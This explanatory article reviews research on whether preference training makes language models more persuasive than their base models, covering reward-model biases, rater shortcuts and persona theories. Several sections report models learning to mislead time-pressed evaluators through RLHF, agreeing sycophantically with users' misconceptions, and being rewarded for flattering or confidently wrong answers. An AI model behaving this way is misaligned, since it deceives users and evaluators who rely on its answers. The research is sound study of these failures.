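# Whether preference optimization makes language models more persuasive than their pretrained base models

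## The three kinds of model and how their persuasiveness is compared

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as predictors of this sort, called base models, which their developers then train further. Usually, developers first train the base model to imitate good answers to instructions. They then use preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people, or models used in their place, have picked over an alternative.

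Raters may prefer an answer because it is right or because it is long, orderly and firmly worded, and a rater in a hurry cannot always tell the difference. This has led to a dispute over whether preference optimization makes models more persuasive than their base models, and whether any gain in persuasiveness comes with a gain in truthfulness. Much of the dispute depends on which models a study compared and what it measured.

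### From base model to chat model

Pretraining produces the base model. Developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text, rewarding it only for giving high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and a saved copy of the model from every stage. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the kinds of text that other open models use, along with a large new collection of academic PDFs. A shorter "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering.

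A pretrained base model continues documents. Given the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?", it may supply the capital or add four more quiz questions, since either is a likely continuation of a page containing that question. Advertisements, sermons and forum arguments are common on the web, so a base model has plenty of persuasive writing to draw on, but nothing in its training objective directs it to persuade the person typing.

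Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it on prompts paired with example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now only within those answers. For the instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, safety and other subjects. Other language models wrote many of the answers, and the team replaced older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Nobody ranks the model's own answers at this stage. The model learns to imitate the length and tone of the examples as well as their content, so it can become more assertive than its base model without raters favoring assertive answers.

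Preference optimization uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to prompts, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

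Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same mathematics as the method that uses a separate reward model, but it trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to the gap in the starting model.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. Truth matters only to the extent that it influenced the person or model that judged the comparison. Some comparisons had no judge. For part of Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues treated an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. For another part, GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

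Many recent models then go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers. For a mathematics problem, Olmo 3's checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. But the same stage also includes open-ended chat, where a language model scores the answer for quality without a reference answer. The same training run can therefore reward a model both for being right and for seeming good.

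### Style, effect and correctness

A model might write, "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." The firm wording is a matter of style. If a reader accepts the answer without looking it up, that is a persuasive effect. The answer is also inaccurate, because the capital is Port Vila. Style, persuasive effect and accuracy can each change without the others, so a study that measures one of them has not necessarily measured the other two.

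The sentence about Vanuatu comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured assertiveness by counting phrases. They gave nine released models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using 49 differently worded prompts. In most of the prompts, they asked the model to express how certain it was. They then searched about 125,000 answers for 76 strengtheners (phrases like "I'm sure") and 105 weakeners (phrases like "perhaps"). They built these lists over six rounds of reading answers, writing search patterns and checking samples by hand, until the patterns were right more than 90% of the time.

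Such counts are easy to make and repeat, but they score a plain answer as neutral, while readers take it as certain. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiment, 25 people saw questions about obscure capitals with only the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time both when the opening contained a strengthener and when it was plain, such as "The answer is". After a weakener, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. A model could therefore become much more convincing by dropping weakeners such as "perhaps", even if it added no strengtheners such as "I'm sure".

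Length and layout are easier to measure than the quality of an argument or analogy, because a program can count characters, headings and lists. To score quality, researchers often use another language model, called a judge model. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared one such judge with people. Fifteen raters scored 90 explanations for the quality of their analogies, using the same scale as the judge, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's. The correlation ranged from 0.50 for explanations by a Llama model to 0.81 for those by a Qwen model, and the judge was itself a Qwen model. This level of agreement is enough to distinguish strong analogies from absent ones, but not to establish a small difference between two models. Ettinger and colleagues also report that judge models tend to favor longer answers, so their scores for convincingness may partly reflect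 length.

Measuring persuasive effect requires human readers. For opinions, the usual measure is belief change against a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because political questions seldom have a known correct answer, a shift in belief does not show whether the model argued honestly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore separately assessed the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

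When questions do have right answers, researchers can measure approval instead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program the model had written. Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The researchers determined correctness separately, using answers from several people who had no time limit for the reading questions and an average of 34 automatic tests for each program.

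Wen and colleagues also kept both quantities separate from the score that training maximizes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts of the time-pressed evaluators, compared with 0.49 for full correctness.

A rise in approval doesn't show on its own that a model has become more persuasive, because a model that gets more answers right should also win more approval. The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, is a better measure, but it can also rise when persuasiveness hasn't changed. Suppose evaluators accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Before training, a model misses 40 easy questions and 40 hard ones, so its false approval rate is 40%. After training, it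 misses 10 easy questions and the same 40 hard ones. The rate rises to 52% because hard questions now account for a larger share of the wrong answers, even though no wrong answer has become more convincing.

Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question in their reading task has just two options, so when both versions are wrong they have picked the same option, and only the supporting argument differs. The programming task allows a less exact comparison, since one wrong program may fail every test and another may fail only a rare case.

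### What a fair comparison needs

An ideal study would compare copies of one model saved at the end of each training stage. It would ask every copy the same questions in the same words and show readers answers that were equally accurate. Any remaining difference in how many readers were persuaded would then be due to the training.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, studied nearly the set of models this comparison needs. They used the same 263 prompts and sampling settings to compare saved copies of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, after each stage of post-training. The prompts were open-ended requests with no right answer, so correctness could not be held fixed. They analysed only the text, so their study can show when a stylistic habit appears but not whether anyone found it convincing.

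Qiu and colleagues could not test the base models in the same way as the other models. Base models respond erratically to a question on its own, so the team showed them three worked examples first. A base model will probably copy the style of its examples, so confident examples can make its answer more confident. The team tried the examples with and without formatting such as lists and bold type. They used the base models only as a rough reference and drew their conclusions from the later training stages.

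Leaving the examples out does not help much. The base versions of Google's Gemma 2 in Xu's study scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question, and readers who reject such a reply are reacting to a missing answer. The chat version is more persuasive, but this comparison does not measure rhetoric. Prompts that instruct the model to persuade add another problem, because a later version may win just by following the instruction.

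Another difficulty is that released chat models combine several training stages. Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 2 base models with chat versions that had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so a difference between them could come from either stage. They also compared three GPT-3 models, one for each stage of training. This design is better if all three were trained from the same pretrained network, but a shared family name does not guarantee that. Commercial developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

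The word "base" can be misleading. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charts, it means a model without training aimed specifically at persuasion, and every model with that label was either a released chat model or an open model that the team had already tuned for conversation. Even some models that have had no training after pretraining were trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included it in Olmo 3's midtraining, and Xu reports that the Qwen 2.5 base models were also trained on it, while the Gemma 2 base models were not. A comparison that starts from an Olmo or Qwen base model may therefore understate the effect of instruction data.

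The phrase "before RLHF" also needs careful reading. Wen and colleagues' starting models had already been fine-tuned to imitate written arguments or correct programs. Their experiment isolates preference optimization better than most, but it compares a preference-trained model with an instruction-tuned one and doesn't show how either would compare with the base model.

The sequence of stages can also be more complicated. Ettinger and colleagues started fine-tuning Olmo 3's instruct version from a model they had already fine-tuned on long reasoning, because the instruct version scored better that way. Comparing that instruct model with its base therefore also means comparing a model trained on step-by-step reasoning with one that has had much less of that training.

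Researchers hold three main views of what a fair comparison would find. The selection view is that training on approval favours persuasive answers whether or not they are correct. The elicitation view is that post-training mostly brings out styles the base model learned in pretraining. The verification view is that the outcome depends on whether correct answers earn more reward than incorrect ones.

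## The case that approval-based training selects for rhetoric

According to the selection view, hurried raters are likely to notice confident wording and tidy structure sooner than a wrong date. If they favor answers with those features, training can lead the model to use them routinely, even on questions where it has no more accurate answer to give.

The argument depends on distinguishing three quantities. True correctness is whether an answer's claims hold up when someone checks them with enough time and the right sources. Human approval is how likely raters are to accept the answer or prefer it to another. The trained reward is the reward model's score, the only one of the three that RLHF raises directly. All three often rise together because raters tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognize them, so the dispute is about cases where they can't.

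### From a rater's shortcut to a model's habit

Checking a claim takes much longer than judging how it reads. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on skimming and keyword matching. When an answer was fluent and well organized, they tended to fill in its gaps and treat its speculation as reasonable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo also expected annotators to look for shortcuts and to judge by fluency more than by facts.

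One hurried rater would do little harm if other raters erred in different directions. Errors that raters share are another matter, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain. Their paper offers a hypothesis and no new data, and it concerns raters worn down by stressful work, but the reasoning applies to any shared leaning. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models. This assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two hidden scores:

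P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in hidden score into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%. If raters can't tell which of two answers is more accurate, and firm wording adds 0.5 to an answer's hidden score, they will choose the firmer answer about 62% of the time. A reward model that reproduces these choices will score firm answers about 0.5 higher. If firm wording added 0.5 for half the raters and subtracted 0.5 for the other half, their choices would average 50% and the reward model would learn no preference for either wording. But when all raters share the same preference, collecting ten times as many comparisons only makes the 62% estimate more precise.

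A reward model can also favor a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, while trying to keep everything else the same. It compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs per feature. On average, the added feature had a positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and a weakly negative one with people's (−0.12).

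The reward models' training data slightly favored jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 comparisons from that data and found that when only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon far more consistently than that. Some of the pressure towards rhetoric may therefore arise when the reward model learns from raters' choices, in which case more careful raters would not remove all of it.

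Judge models used in place of human raters have their own biases. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more flattering version of an answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The last step is optimization. Suppose a model writes several answers to a question it can't solve. All of them may be wrong, but the reward model will score the better organized or more firmly worded ones higher, and training then makes answers like them more likely. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the model can vary its presentation more easily than it can improve its accuracy.

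### Whether raters mistake firmness for accuracy

In an early study of human raters, Hosking and colleagues began by examining what a single quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

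Crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer also seemed to affect their judgments about specific errors. They reported more factual errors in an answer when the researchers paired it with a request it had not been written for, although a mismatched request cannot make a claim false.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to vary the style of the models' answers. One instruction told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and two others to use complex or simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,500 answers for quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers contained, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They acknowledge that their own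 ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew when answers were assertive and shrank when they were cautious. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a style instruction, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

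Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear. Firm wording may raise an answer's score, or a good answer may come across as firm.

Firm answers may also deserve their higher scores. The instruction to sound unsure raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and some of the other answers were unhelpful too. Cohere's Command 52B model, when asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about it and described how to make regular gin. A rater who gave this answer a low score was judging its content. Hosking and colleagues left out refusals when they compared error rates, so the missed errors are better evidence for the selection view than the correlation is.

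Raters would also be right to trust firm wording if models used it only when they had good grounds for confidence. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, using political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They had GPT-4 assess the statements, estimated its internal certainty, and measured how assertive its explanations were. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations stayed highly assertive when certainty was low. This doesn't show that firm answers were less accurate, and GPT-4 had already been through preference training, which may have caused part of the mismatch.

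Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared persuasive false answers with true ones. Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a false answer that argued for the misconception. To make the false answers convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

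The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer, which came with an argument, above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

People showed a similar pattern. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the false answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. They were judging responses to someone else's supposed misconception, so they had no mistaken belief of their own to defend.

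The test was deliberately hard. A model in ordinary use doesn't pick its falsehoods from thousands of drafts, and the true answers weren't selected in a comparable way. The researchers also warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true. The hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that learning music helps boost your thinking.

### What the preference data reward

To see what raters reward in ordinary comparisons, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or more authoritative. An authoritative answer, by their definition, is confident or forceful and may lack nuance. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice:

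P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. The model predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, about as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore captured most of what that reward model could use.

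No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning, but Sharma and colleagues do not list it among the strongest predictors. The analysis may underestimate its effect, because GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the answers, and any mistakes would weaken the measured relationship.

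A newer analysis of the same dataset, HH-RLHF, also found a penalty for hedging. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the features that distinguish answers, rather than choosing them in advance, and controlled for length. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. This feature combines honest doubt with evasion, which raters have good reason to dislike. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these comparisons may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

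Other datasets gave different results. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. In PRISM, where participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, and answers that refused to express any personal opinion lost 14. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern taste in style and provide little evidence about whether style hides errors.

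*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the preference for agreement, including whether the agreement was deserved. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases, less validating in 24.9%, and equally validating in the rest. The gap between the first two figures was 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study their differing values.

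Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Some of the preference for matching the user's beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found in this dataset may therefore reflect raters rewarding warranted agreement. Chatbot Arena looks worse, with a gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while raters in Community Alignment slightly disfavored agreement with such claims.

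These results weaken the claim that human raters in general want flattery, and suggest that the preference depends on who the raters are and what they are told to do. Agreement is different from assertiveness, since a model can flatter a user in hedged language or contradict one forcefully, but Movva and colleagues' results for definitive answers also vary across datasets. The selection view is more plausible as the claim that training favors whatever cues its particular raters reward, which often include confidence.

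Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not rule out a subtler problem. If most user claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general. The same could happen with confidence if most of the confident answers raters see are correct.

### Whether training exploits what raters reward

A correlation between assertiveness and approval doesn't show that training will make a model more assertive. The reward model might rely on some other feature that often accompanies firm wording, or the language model might earn reward more easily by becoming more accurate. But as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that predicts raters' choices even if it doesn't cause them.

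The cleanest test of this step concerns formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed examples containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one only in its formatting. Without these pairs, a reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. With added list pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data, it did so 77.5% of the time. For bold type, adding the same proportion of pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

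Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train versions of Llama 3 8B. The trained models used more bold type and lists than the original model, and the size of the increase depended on the bias in the reward. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training than when it learned from a fixed set. Even the reward model trained on the filtered data increased formatting, so deleting the obvious examples was not enough to remove the bias.

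This partly answers the objection. A slight bias in the comparisons can become a strong habit in the model, because changing the format is usually easier than improving the content. But the added pairs all favored bold type, which can be applied to any answer without changing what it says. Real preferences about assertiveness are less consistent, and firm wording is harder to separate from an answer's meaning.

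It may also be hard to remove one cue without strengthening another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated cues, each of which carries some information about quality. If developers correct for one, training can reinforce the others more.

Evidence about habits closer to rhetoric is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps on scores from a judge model, whose grading instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. They picked 20 values likely to make the judge reward sycophancy. Emphasizing those values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Training shifted the model toward what the judge rewarded, but only modestly, even under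 conditions meant to produce the shift.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model used for Claude 2. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As they drew more answers from a version of Claude 1.3, up to 32, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to adjust its feedback to what the user liked. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

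In another test, the researchers told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer with the highest reward was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a false one highest.

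Of these studies, only Hosking and colleagues' directly compares how assertive trained models are, and they call the comparison preliminary. They plotted crowdworkers' quality scores against their assertiveness ratings for several models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was the most assertive and Command 52B was the least. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama's assertiveness more than the quality of its answers.

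The two models came from different companies and differed greatly in size. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, though not with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so both models had some preference training. Hosking and colleagues call for a test with equivalent base models.

Llama also changed its style more than the other models when instructed to, so its high assertiveness may partly reflect how closely it follows instructions. With no style instruction, it answered a question about sloe gin by warning that making the drink at home could be tricky and might be illegal, and it suggested buying an alternative. When told to be assertive, it called sloe gin a classic and began listing the ingredients.

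## The case that post-training brings out habits learned in pretraining

According to the elicitation view, post-training mostly determines which style a model uses when the user gives no hint about style. The base model would already be able to write persuasively, because its training text includes courtroom speeches, newspaper columns, sales copy and many explanations by people who were sure of their subject, and a network that predicts such text well can also produce it. Llama 2 13B Chat showed a similar flexibility after post-training. A single instruction, without retraining, turned its warnings about sloe gin into a confident recipe, because it could already write both ways.

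*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) provides direct evidence that a base model can persuade. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested GPT-3 davinci, an early base model from OpenAI. They started with six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. In a survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of those who had not read an article on the topic agreed with the original article's main point, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original.

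Some of this effect took little rhetorical skill to produce. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and readers who had never considered the question might have believed any article that said so. The study also didn't include a preference-trained version of GPT-3, which might have been more persuasive.

### The assistant as one character among many

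Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version of the elicitation view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network has to model people, including their goals and ways of talking, to predict a speech or a forum quarrel. Post-training then brings out and refines one character, the Assistant. Each example answer is evidence about what this character is like. If the answers are firm and unhedged, training should make the model write more like people who talk that way, and it may also pick up some of their other traits.

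Characters' traits seem to carry over from training text to the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits appeared in the assistant's answers. However, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had chat models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly along one dimension, with roles such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. The roles were arranged in nearly the same way in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. However, the team fed the base model answers that the chat version had written, so this shows that it distinguishes the characters, not that it would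 play them unprompted.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the direction that separates the assistant from other roles in a chat model and added it to the base model's activations while it completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and less often about religious callings. These professionals tend to speak with authority, so a model could pick up their manner along with their helpfulness, but the team did not measure assertiveness.

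### A thousand examples and a few changed words

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an older form of the elicitation view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a few examples should be enough for this later training.

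To test whether post-training brings out habits learned in pretraining, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference stage. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

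So a model without preference training can win more approval than one with it. But approval had already influenced the choice of LIMA's training examples. Four hundred of them came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where Zhou, Liu and colleagues took top answers with a score of at least 10 from the site's users and discarded any under 1,200 characters.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined whether post-training brings out habits learned in pretraining by comparing Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each step, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three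 92.2% of the time.

The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. These tokens were more common near the start of an answer. Results were similar for two other pairs of models whose tuned versions had learned only by imitating example answers, so this kind of change in style doesn't require preference optimization.

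These figures can make the change look smaller than it is. The base model never had to choose its own opening, and a confident opening makes a confident continuation likely. Much of an answer's rhetoric can also depend on a few tokens. The 7.8% of tokens outside the base model's top three would be about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer. In the experiment on obscure capitals, a few opening words changed whether people relied on an answer or looked it up.

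Newer token-level studies examine reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than preference training, and their results depend on the method. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports almost no change at more than 83% of token positions under one method and more than 98% under a more restrictive one. But a method described in *Rebellious Student* (2026) often makes a token the most likely one even though the base model gave it a probability below one in a thousand. It did this more than ten times as often as the comparison methods. The pattern that Lin and colleagues found is therefore common in post-training but not universal.

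### Bringing out the style with a prompt

If the chat model's style is already available in the base model, a good prompt should bring it out. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers. Other language models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and engagement. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the chat version's 4.67.

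The style of the samples made a large difference. With plainly written samples, the 7B base model's answers averaged 87 words and scored 3.23 for engagement. With URIAL, they averaged 200 words and scored 4.65. But Lin and colleagues modeled URIAL's samples on answers from ChatGPT and similar models, with engaging openings and numbered lists, and they suspect that ChatGPT favors lists because of human feedback. The base model could copy this style from examples, but the style itself probably came partly from preference training.

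Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, had the Llama 2 7B base model imitate the chat model by giving it examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the chat model's reply to the question at hand. On open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers had a word-overlap score of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. This comparison favors the base model because it uses the best of five attempts for the base model but an average for the chat model.

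Without that help, the base model averaged 37 words on contentious yes-or-no questions and usually took one side, while the chat model averaged 412 words and usually presented both sides. The chat model's longer answers were therefore not simply stronger advocacy.

### Reachable abilities and default habits

The main challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that models keep gaining ability long after they learn a style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several base models on increasing numbers of examples. Improvements in formatting leveled off after about 100 examples, while accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising.

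They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24% of the time. In a similar test with multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o instead preferred the more accurate copy, 57% to 20%.

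The mathematics result suggests that a model's style can be more appealing than its accuracy warrants even before preference optimization begins. It also supports the selection view's premise that a judge may reward style over correctness. However, the judge was GPT-4o, not a person, and it may have rated the mathematics copy lower because of the rigid format of sub-questions and answers that copy had learned.

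Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined what it means for a model to have an ability already. They propose measuring the shortest program that gets a given level of performance out of the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

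The program can contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, the model already holds most of what the task needs. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the team looked for short programs that worked.

On the same mathematics test, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The 7B base model required about 5 million bits to reach its best performance. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, though this may be partly because post-training had included practice problems for the test.

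Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. They did not study persuasion, but the same distinction applies. GPT-3 wrote propaganda when given a thesis and three sample articles. A chat model that argues forcefully when asked only for a simple fact, such as the capital of Vanuatu, behaves differently by default, even if the two models are equally capable of persuasion.

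### Explaining by analogy in seven pairs of models

Xu looked inside seven base models for one rhetorical habit, explaining things by analogy. The study also covered their "instruct" versions, which are chat models developed and released using both imitation and preference training.

Xu took 1,000 topics, such as how bar codes work, from Reddit forums where people ask for explanations. Each topic had one set of prompts asking for a literal or technical explanation and another asking for an analogy. At every layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Xu recorded these numbers at the end of each prompt and subtracted the average for literal prompts from the average for analogy prompts:

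v = μ_analogy − μ_literal

This gives a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of v to the numbers x at one layer while the model writes should push its answer towards analogy, a technique called steering:

x′ = x + αv

At high strengths, the original vector made Gemma repeat the word "imagine" over and over, so Xu removed the part of v associated with that word.

Steering worked in the instruct models. When Gemma 2 9B received literal prompts, steering raised its score for analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5. Random vectors of the same size left its overall score unchanged. Asking the model for an analogy worked better than steering, with a score of 4.38.

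Xu extracted an analogy direction from every base model, but steering with it had much less effect in some models than in others. The scores below combine analogy quality, fluency and relevance to the question, using the best layer for each model. A similarity of 1 means the base and instruct models have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

| Model pair | Steered base score | Steered instruct score | Highest similarity, any two layers | Similarity at the same layer |
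|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
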